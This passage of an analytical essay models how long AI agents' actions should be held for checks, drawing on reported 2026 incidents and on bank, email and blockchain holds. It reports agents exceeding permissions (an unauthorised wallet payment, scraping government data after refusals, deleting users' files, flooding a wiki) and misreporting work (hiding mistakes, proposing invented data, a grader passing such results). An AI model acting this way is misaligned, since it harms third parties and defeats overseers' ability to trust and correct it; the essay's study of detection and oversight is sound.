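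OpenAI later conceded that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. This is like a release check in which the checker raises a correct flag and a person clears it. A longer hold would have changed that decision only if it had also brought new information or a different reviewer.

### Who notices

The affected organisations often noticed nothing. The Australian agency learned of the visit from OpenAI's email, and neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had detected anything. The supplier in the purchasing example had a reason to look because it was expecting money, but the owner of a copied file still has the file and so has no similar reason to check.

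Deleted data is easier to detect because people notice it is gone when they need it. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) records that OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol deleted users' files and entire working databases without their consent. A business probably notices a missing database the next time it needs it, perhaps within minutes, but an old file can be gone for months before anybody opens the folder. The entry is an AI-generated summary of press reports, so it is better evidence that such deletions happened than of their details.

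Agents can also post messages where nobody is reading. Outside researchers found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on DSEwiki, a site for German software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. The researchers published their findings on 4 September, and OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The publication date is little help in working out how long the posts went unnoticed, because OpenAI already knew about them. OpenAI said in a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* that it had considered the episode similar to ones it had reported before. The posts were deleted, but the researchers rebuilt the pages from the wiki's edit history.

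An agent's own account of its work is an unreliable way to find errors. The model that paid from the stranger's wallet reported the job as done without mentioning where the money came from. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI*, a Romanian news report, describes summaries in which GPT-5.6 Sol included instructions for its later steps to hide mistakes. In one, an agent that could not find some historical data proposed inventing plausible values and telling the user only if asked. OpenAI detected such behaviour in 2.15% of the summaries it monitored while training GPT-5.6 Sol and in 0.27% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra.

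Automatic checks on the result can miss such errors too, because a correct answer may not show how the agent obtained it. In another case, an OpenAI model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website without permission. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that the model grading its answers marked some of them correct.

### What a hold with a check could have caught

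The errors were quick to find once somebody looked. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack on Hugging Face, and had identified all three cases by the next day. The cases involved six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed, or about one in 23,500. For most of the 12 to 16 weeks before the earliest discovery, therefore, nobody had made this search. The reviewers knew from OpenAI's case what to search for, which they would not have known in April.

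OpenAI likewise discovered the wallet payment only after it expanded its monitoring in September. The model's recorded reasoning from June included a question about whether using the funds was ethical, so the evidence existed before the payment.

The following estimates assume that a check runs during the hold. They are judgements based on the published accounts, and nobody has tested them.

| Case | A check that might have exposed the error | Enough time? |
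|---|---|---|
| API key and wallet | Did the operator supply this key or wallet? | An hour is ample |
| Medicare files | Why does the agent keep going after the site has refused it repeatedly? | An hour, if a person is available |
| Harmful package | The registry's own security scan, before publication instead of after | About an hour |
| Three organisations | A search of the records for contact with outside systems | A day or two |
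| Deleted files and databases | Does the owner agree to this list of deletions? | A day, if the owner answers |
| Hugging Face | A second opinion on the alert of 27 June | Unclear, because staff had already cleared it |

A list of approved sites might not have prevented the Medicare case, because the portal was a sensible source for research on medical spending. The agent's continued attempts after each refusal were a better sign of a problem than its choice of site.

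Faulty software belongs in the first group as well. In March, a researcher at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, used AI-written code to build a dashboard for running agents (METR, 2026). A fault in the code silently switched off the login check, and somebody stole a METR API key for publicly available models. Opening the dashboard without logging in would have exposed the fault in a minute.

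These estimates also assume that actions were held so that a check could run. Anthropic and its testing partner believed that the test machines had no internet access, and told the models so. An operator who thinks that no action can leave the system has no reason to hold any. Message-logging theory assumes that a system can tell an output from an internal message, but in these tests the operators could not. Only a hold at the edge of the machine or network, like the one Kairos uses, would have applied to actions that nobody expected.

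### What a list of discovered errors leaves out

By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 incidents. Most had occurred in May or June, and Forlini reports that the company did not discover or disclose them until months later. These delays, and those in the table above, may not be typical. OpenAI warns that its cases are individual examples and do not measure how often such behaviour occurs.

Errors that nobody has found yet cannot be on any list. Let *F*(*x*) be the share of all errors that somebody discovers within *x* days. If a list appears *a* days after a group of errors occurred, the share of listed errors discovered within *x* days is

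*F*(*x*) / *F*(*a*), for *x* ≤ *a*

Recent errors will look quickly discovered on any list of known errors, whether or not detection has improved, because the list omits errors nobody has discovered yet. Suppose people discover half of all errors within 10 days and another quarter within 100 days, and never discover the rest. On a list published 100 days after the errors occurred, two thirds would have been discovered within 10 days, though the true share is half. On a list published after 10 days, all of them would have been discovered that quickly. The newest incident on OpenAI's list occurred on 6 October, ten days before Forlini's report, so its discovery could not have taken longer than that.

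Quick discoveries can also go unreported, which has the opposite effect. An employee who cancels a wrong email after ten seconds has no reason to report it. If companies reported only a tenth of the errors they discovered within 10 days and all of the later ones, the list after 100 days would show about 17% discovered within 10 days. The same delays can produce 17%, 67% or 100%, depending on who reports and when.

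Publication rules also delay reports of some errors. OpenAI published its first six reports on 16 September under a new system described in its *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. The Medicare case was not among them, although the company had known about it for a month. Tom's Hardware explains that cases affecting a third party go on a slower track. The earliest reports therefore contain fewer cases in which an action has left the system. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue drawn mostly from public reports, acknowledges that it may lack much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report.

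Many of the known delays depend on when companies happened to search. OpenAI discovered three of its first six cases on the same day, 25 May. If a company reviewed all its agents' records every 30 days and caught every error, the delays would average 15 days, however obvious or subtle the errors were. A company can also search only the records it still has. If OpenAI and Anthropic had deleted their records after 30 days, they could not have found the Medicare visit, the wallet payment or the earliest of Anthropic's cases by searching them.

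No company appears to have published the full distribution of how long its agents' errors go unnoticed, or how long its staff take to review the agents' actions. The evidence closest to ordinary work is one operator's record of 22 silent failures, which took up to 60 days to discover. A company could measure its own detection times more reliably by planting harmless errors, such as a wrong reference number on an internal invoice, and recording when somebody reports each one. Because it would know how many errors it had planted, it could also count the ones nobody found.

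## How long should an action be held?

Some of the 2026 discoveries would have required holding actions for months, but a company that held every action that long would get little done. A simple model shows when to hold an action and for how long.

### A model of the hold

Five quantities matter for a single action:

- *p* is the probability that the action is wrong.
- *L* is the loss that the company avoids by stopping a wrong action before release. If it could later recover part of the money, *L* is only the rest.
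- *c* is the cost of an hour's delay.
- *q* is the share of errors that the company's checks ever find.
- *τ* is the mean time the checks take to find those errors.

The model assumes that the time to discovery follows an exponential distribution, so a findable error that is still undiscovered always has the same chance of coming to light in the next hour. After *h* hours, the checks have yet to find a share e<sup>−h/τ</sup> of the findable errors. The expected cost of holding for *h* hours is

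C(h) = c·h + p·L·(1 − q + q·e<sup>−h/τ</sup>)

The first term is the cost of delay. The second is the expected loss from errors that get out, either because the checks never find them or because they haven't found them yet. Every extra hour costs *c* and saves a little less than the hour before. The best hold ends when the two are equal:

h* = τ · ln(p·q·L / (c·τ)), or zero if this is negative

For the 50,000-dollar payment, suppose that 1% of such payments are wrong, that checks find 80% of the errors, after half an hour on average, and that delay costs 20 dollars an hour. The best hold is then 0.5 × ln(400 / 10), or about 1.84 hours.

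| Expected cost | No hold | Hold of 1.84 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | $0 | $37 |
| Errors the checks never find | $100 | $100 |
| Errors the checks would find, but not before release | $400 | $10 |
| Total | $500 | $147 |

A payment released after this hold still has a 0.22% chance of being wrong. Even an endless hold would only lower this to 0.20%, because the checks can't detect the remaining errors. If the company wants a lower limit (a smaller *ε* in the release condition), it needs a different check.

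For the same reason, broader checks save more than faster ones in this example. If the checks found 95% of errors instead of 80%, the expected cost would fall to 74 dollars. If they found the same 80% twice as fast, it would fall only to 127 dollars.

### When waiting stops being worthwhile

Slower detection first lengthens the best hold and then shortens it to nothing. With the other values unchanged:

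| Mean time to find an error | Best hold | Findable errors caught | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 1.8 hours | 97.5% | $147 |
| 2 hours | 4.6 hours | 90% | $232 |
| 7.4 hours | 7.4 hours | 63% | $394 |
| 15 hours | 4.3 hours | 25% | $486 |
| 20 hours | None | 0% | $500 |
| 336 hours (two weeks) | None | 0% | $500 |

The best hold gets longer as the average detection time rises to 7.4 hours. Beyond that, each hour of waiting exposes so few errors that the company does better with a shorter hold. When detection takes two weeks on average, the first hour of a hold costs 20 dollars and avoids an expected loss of 1.19 dollars, and later hours avoid even less. A two-week hold would cost 6,720 dollars in delay to avoid an expected loss of 253 dollars.

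A payment whose best hold time is zero can still be risky, but waiting is a poor way to reduce that risk, so the company has to look for another.

The agent could make the action smaller. If it sends the supplier 100 dollars and pays the rest once the supplier confirms receipt, a wrong account number puts only 100 dollars at risk. The supplier can also notice if the test payment doesn't arrive.

The company could find a better check, such as a half-hour phone call instead of a two-week wait for a complaint, or it could decide not to act. If the agent proposes an optional purchase that would bring in 300 dollars but has an expected loss of 500, the company should turn it down.

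Acting in small steps helps only if the company can stop the remaining steps in time. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) describes a hypothetical trading agent whose borrowing drifts upwards and would reach its limit after 20 seconds. The paper's formula gives an average detection delay of about 3.5 seconds if software checks the agent every tenth of a second, and more than 17 minutes if it checks every 30 seconds.

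### Checks that finish at a known time

Many checks don't find errors gradually. A security scan, a test or a manager's daily review produces nothing until it finishes, at some time *T*. A hold shorter than *T* then costs money and catches nothing, and a hold longer than *T* adds delay without catching any more. Only two candidates remain: no hold, or a hold of exactly *T*. The longer one is better if

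c·T < p·q·L

If a check of the 50,000-dollar payment takes two hours and finds 80% of errors, holding for two hours costs an expected 140 dollars, against 500 for no hold. Holding for one hour costs 520 because it delays the payment without leaving time for the check to finish. Holding until the check finishes costs less than not holding as long as the check takes under 20 hours.

How long to hold an action also depends on whether a check can clear it or only raise an alarm. The 1.84-hour hold suits a check that can only raise alarms, such as watching for complaints, because the company never learns that the payment is right. If somebody phones the supplier, the supplier may confirm the account, and the company can then release the payment at once. If the answer takes half an hour on average, the expected cost is 110 dollars instead of 147.

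### Where the numbers come from

Software developers have faced a similar choice for decades, since testing for longer finds more faults but delays the release. Nagaraju and Fiondella, in *Online Optimal Release Time for Non-homogeneous Poisson Process Software Reliability Growth Model*, restate a solution that Okumoto and Goel published in 1980:

t* = (1/b) · log(a·b·(c<sub>2</sub> − c<sub>1</sub>) / c<sub>3</sub>)

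Here *a* is the expected number of faults, *b* the rate at which testing finds them, c<sub>2</sub> − c<sub>1</sub> the extra cost of fixing a fault after release, and c<sub>3</sub> the cost of testing per unit of time. Substituting 1/*τ* for *b*, *pq* for *a*, *L* for c<sub>2</sub> − c<sub>1</sub> and *c* for c<sub>3</sub> gives the hold formula.

Nagaraju and Fiondella tried the formula on a record of 397 faults, using cost figures they chose for illustration. They started with the early part of the record and recalculated the best release time as faults were added, as a real team would have to. The formula first recommended release at 30,500 time units. Releasing then would have cost 2.32 million dollars, 20.8% more than the lowest possible cost. Waiting for another 20 recalculations would have cut the excess to about 5%, and releasing at 51,000 units would have cut it to 0.3%. They suggest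 waiting until the formula has recommended release several times in a row. This is one data set, and the lowest possible cost could be calculated only from the full record.

A company that estimates *q* and *τ* from its agents' past errors is likely to be too optimistic, because its records contain only the errors that somebody discovered. Suppose it believes that its checks take half an hour when they actually take two hours. The expected cost of its 1.84-hour hold would then be 296 dollars, compared with 232 for the best hold. The 1.84-hour hold would still have a lower expected cost than no hold.

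### What the model leaves out

A fraudster can choose the detection time, which in the model depends only on the checks. Someone who puts a false account number on an invoice due in 30 days knows that the real supplier won't complain before then, so a hold of two hours or two weeks gives the company no warning. A hold long enough to defeat this trick could last a month. It is better to seek evidence that the fraudster can't delay, for example by calling the supplier at the phone number in the company's own records.

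The model also assumes the company can wait indefinitely at a constant hourly cost, but delay often costs nothing until a deadline and a lot afterwards. Missing a 2% early-payment discount on 50,000 dollars costs 1,000 dollars at once. The other party sets some deadlines. *Agentic Settlement Protocol* (2026), a design for purchases by agents, gives typical times after which a seller's reservation expires: minutes for an appointment, hours for goods in stock, and hours or days for travel.

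If the deadline falls before the best hold ends, the company should hold until just before the deadline. With the earlier values and ten minutes available, the expected cost is 390 dollars, compared with 500 for no hold and 147 for a full one. If the only check takes two hours, a ten-minute hold does not help. The company also has to leave time for the release to take effect. The reference version of the *Agentic Settlement Protocol* stops issuing goods a few minutes before the buyer could reclaim the money, so that the payment can become final first.

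A third omission is errors that affect many actions together. Suppose the agent pays 40 invoices of $50,000 each, using a single template that has a 1% chance of making them all wrong. The expected loss is $20,000, the same as if each invoice had an independent 1% chance of being wrong. But the company faces a 1% chance of losing $2 million at once, which may be more than it can survive.

When the same error would affect all 40 payments, the company can also release one and hold the other 39 until the first payee confirms receipt. If that takes five hours, the delay costs 3,900 dollars, and the expected loss on the first payment is 500. If the confirmation is reliable, the total is 4,400 dollars instead of 20,000.

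### What existing holds wait for

Holds already in use range from seconds to about a week, and the differences make sense once one asks what each is waiting for.

| Hold | Usual length | Event it waits for | If nothing happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undo-send for email | 5 seconds to 2 minutes | The sender notices a slip | The email goes out |
| UK bank's delay on a suspicious payment | Up to 4 business days | The payer or another party answers the bank's questions | The bank has to decide |
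| Staged software rollout | The developer decides | The first users run into faults | More users get the new version |
| Challenge period on a blockchain | Often about a week | Somebody proves that a result is wrong | The result becomes final |

Gmail lets a sender cancel a message for up to 30 seconds, which suits a person who notices a missing attachment or a wrong name just after pressing the button. Outlook for Mac can delay a message by up to 120 seconds, according to Microsoft's *Undo Send in Outlook for Mac*. Both features rely on the sender looking at the screen. An agent's operator is usually not looking, so a 30-second hold in an agent's mail tool would delay messages without adding a check. A two-minute hold could still help if software scanned the message during that time.

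Bank delays are longer because the bank has to reach a person. Since 30 October 2024, UK banks may delay an outgoing payment by up to four business days if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by somebody other than the payer. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024) says the delay is for contacting the payer or a third party such as the police, and must last no longer than that takes. An unusual payment justifies a first inquiry, but it isn't necessarily suspicious. The rule could cover payment of an invoice that a fraudster has altered, but it wouldn't cover a payment to an account number that the purchasing agent misread, so the company can't count on its bank to hold the misdirected payment.

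A staged rollout gives a new version of a program to a small share of users, then to more if no serious faults appear. It resembles the test payment because both provide evidence through a small initial release. The time needed depends on how many people use the new version and how quickly a fault would show.

Optimistic rollups are blockchain networks that process transactions separately and post only the results to a main chain. Each result then goes through a challenge period, when anyone may submit proof that it is wrong. If nobody does, the network accepts it. A computer can recheck the transactions quickly, but the period is long partly to leave time for an honest objection that an attacker is trying to keep off the chain.

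A hold must leave enough time for a cancellation to take effect. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), a proposal for agents, describes a trading agent that submits a 50,000-dollar trade, which can't take effect for 64 blocks (a block is the batch of transactions that a blockchain adds at one time). Five blocks later, the agent's owner suspects that somebody has tampered with the agent and withdraws its permission to trade. The withdrawal needs about 20 blocks to become final, so it takes effect at about block 25 and the trade fails. If she withdrew permission at block 50, the withdrawal would become final at about block 70, too late to be sure of stopping the trade.

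She therefore has about 44 blocks, or just under nine minutes at 12 seconds a block, to notice the problem. A hold has to cover both the time to discover an error and the time a stop order takes to work, and people can use only the first part to review the action.

### Payments that cannot wait for the evidence

Sometimes a payment is due before anyone can show which payment is right. Cheque payments have this problem. If a company issues a new cheque to correct the payee, somebody can still cash the old one until the bank stops it. New York State's Comptroller found that this led to a duplicate payment of 544 dollars at the City University of New York, which the university never recovered.

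*ActWithin* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines how much money can go to the wrong recipients in this window. In its example, a finance agent must make payments of 12, 4, 4 and 4 units. Before leaving the agent alone, the payer approves the original recipients, one alternative recipient for each payment, and a rule that at most one payment may go to an alternative. A later business decision determines which plan applies, but the payments fall due before the settlement service can verify that decision.

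Suppose the decision is to redirect the 12-unit payment, and an attacker controls the agent. Every transfer the attacker requests has a valid signature, an approved recipient and the right amount. The settlement service could limit the damage in two ways:

| Limit on payments to alternative recipients | Worst the attacker can do | Wrong payments |
|---|---|---|
| A total of 12 units | Pay 12 to the outdated recipient and 4 to each of three alternatives | 24 units |
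| One payment | Pay 12 to the outdated recipient and 4 to one alternative | 16 units |

The amount limit must be at least 12, or the service would reject the correct plan. That leaves room for three small payments, while the limit on the number of payments leaves room for one.

No rule can guarantee less than 16 without blocking a legitimate plan. The attacker's four payments in the second row are the same ones an honest agent would send if the decision had been to redirect one of the 4-unit payments. The service can't distinguish the two cases, so it has to accept both.

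In general, if the payer allows up to *q* redirected payments of unchanged amounts, the worst case is the sum of the 2*q* largest payments. The attacker sends *q* of them to outdated recipients and redirects *q* others that should have stayed as they were. (This *q* is a number of payments, not the share of errors found.)

Waiting comes in because only the payments that fall due before the evidence arrives count towards the total:

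| Payments due before the evidence | Worst case |
|---|---|
| All four | 16 units |
| The three 4-unit payments | 8 units |
| One 4-unit payment | 4 units |
| None | 0 |

The company should therefore set a separate hold for each payment. Holding the whole batch until the evidence arrives would miss the early deadlines, and releasing it all at the first deadline would take an unnecessary risk on payments that could have waited.

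How much counting payments improves on limiting their total depends on the payments. In batches of 16 to 64 payments built from simulated bank transactions, with a quarter of the payments open to redirection, counting lowered the worst case by 16–17%. The reduction was 10–13% on a second set of amounts, and only 2.7% on that set's original payment sequences with one redirection allowed. The two limits are equally good if at least half the payments may change or if all are the same size.

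The analysis assumes that the agent is already under an attacker's control and that the payer has listed every acceptable alternative beforehand. It doesn't estimate how often that happens or how much of the money would come back. It also doesn't cover misread account numbers, because the service would refuse to pay an account that isn't on the approved list.

### When nobody answers

A hold that waits for a person needs a rule for what happens if the person doesn't reply. Undo-send and challenge periods release the action, while the February 2026 runtime in *Right to History* treats a timeout as a refusal.

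That runtime gives every agent a budget for its actions and, when an action goes on hold, reserves the amount it would use. If a person refuses the action or the time limit passes, the agent gets back 80% of that amount. In one test, a refused action with 15 units reserved reduced a budget of 1,000 to 997. The paper justifies keeping the other 20% on the grounds that the runtime has already done some work and that the loss deters agents from flooding a reviewer with requests. It doesn't claim that 20% is the best rate. An agent also loses the 20% when a legitimate request expires only because the reviewer was away. Without a time limit, an action can stay on hold indefinitely.

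A reviewer's silence during a hold is evidence that an action is right only if the reviewer looked at it. If the reviewer was asleep, a held payment is as likely to be wrong as it was before the hold. A runtime that releases actions when nobody objects should at least record whether anybody opened the request.

The default then depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Releasing the unread 50,000-dollar payment has an expected loss of 500 dollars. Refusing it might cost a 100-dollar late fee, and the agent can ask again tomorrow, so refusal is the better default. A wrong reminder about this afternoon's meeting does little harm, but a reminder held until after the meeting is useless, so the runtime should send it.

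Refusing an action can be as final as releasing it, so refusal isn't always the cautious option. For example, the agent may be trying to warn customers that their passwords have leaked, or to pay an insurance premium an hour before the cover lapses. Such actions need a second person whom the runtime can contact before time runs out.

Attackers can exploit either default. If silence means release, they can submit a payment late on a Friday before a holiday. If silence means refusal, they can block the company's legitimate payments by overwhelming the reviewer with requests.

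UK banks face the same question when their four days run out. Some firms asked the Financial Conduct Authority what to do if they were still suspicious but had found no evidence. It replied that a delay does not change the terms on which a bank may refuse a payment. The delay therefore gives the bank time to gather evidence but no new power to refuse one without it. Several firms also wanted to use the delay to talk customers out of a payment, since a customer who trusts a fraudster may go to another bank after a refusal. The regulator confirmed that the rules don't prevent banks from using the delay this way.

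An agent whose request expires may also look for another way to carry out the action. The runtime should report that nobody answered, which gives the agent a reason to wait. If it reports that the payment was wrong, the agent might try a different account.

### The case for speed

With the values used here, most actions shouldn't wait. A hold is worthwhile only if *p·q·L* is greater than *c·τ*. At a 1% error rate, that means only payments above 1,250 dollars are worth holding. Below that, an hour's delay costs more than the errors it would prevent. If the agent made fewer than one mistake in 4,000 payments, even the 50,000-dollar payment should go out immediately.

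Urgency also shortens the best hold. For the 50,000-dollar payment, the best hold falls to zero once delay costs more than 800 dollars an hour. Delay in blocking a stolen card or disconnecting a server under attack may easily cost more than that, and an unnecessary block is usually simple to lift. Warnings to other people are urgent too, as OpenAI's 29-day wait before telling the Australian agency illustrates.

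Releasing an action can also expose an error that no check would find, as the missing money did in the purchasing example. If someone can reverse the action, acting first, as GoEX does, may therefore catch more errors than holding it. This reason for acting first is weaker when the remedy is less certain, and it does not apply to a transfer to a stranger or a disclosed secret.

The harm from delay is easy to underestimate because it often falls on someone other than the person who sets the hold. A UK bank that delays a payment must refund any interest and charges the customer incurs as a direct result, but not wider losses such as a missed investment. A shop that hasn't been paid may assume the customer has cancelled, and keep the goods. Rules that took effect in the same month also require banks to reimburse many victims of payment fraud. A bank that counted only its own costs would therefore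 hold payments longer than its customers would choose, but the four-day limit restrains it. A company that sells agents, or a manager who answers for an agent's mistakes but not its delays, has the same incentive and usually no such limit.
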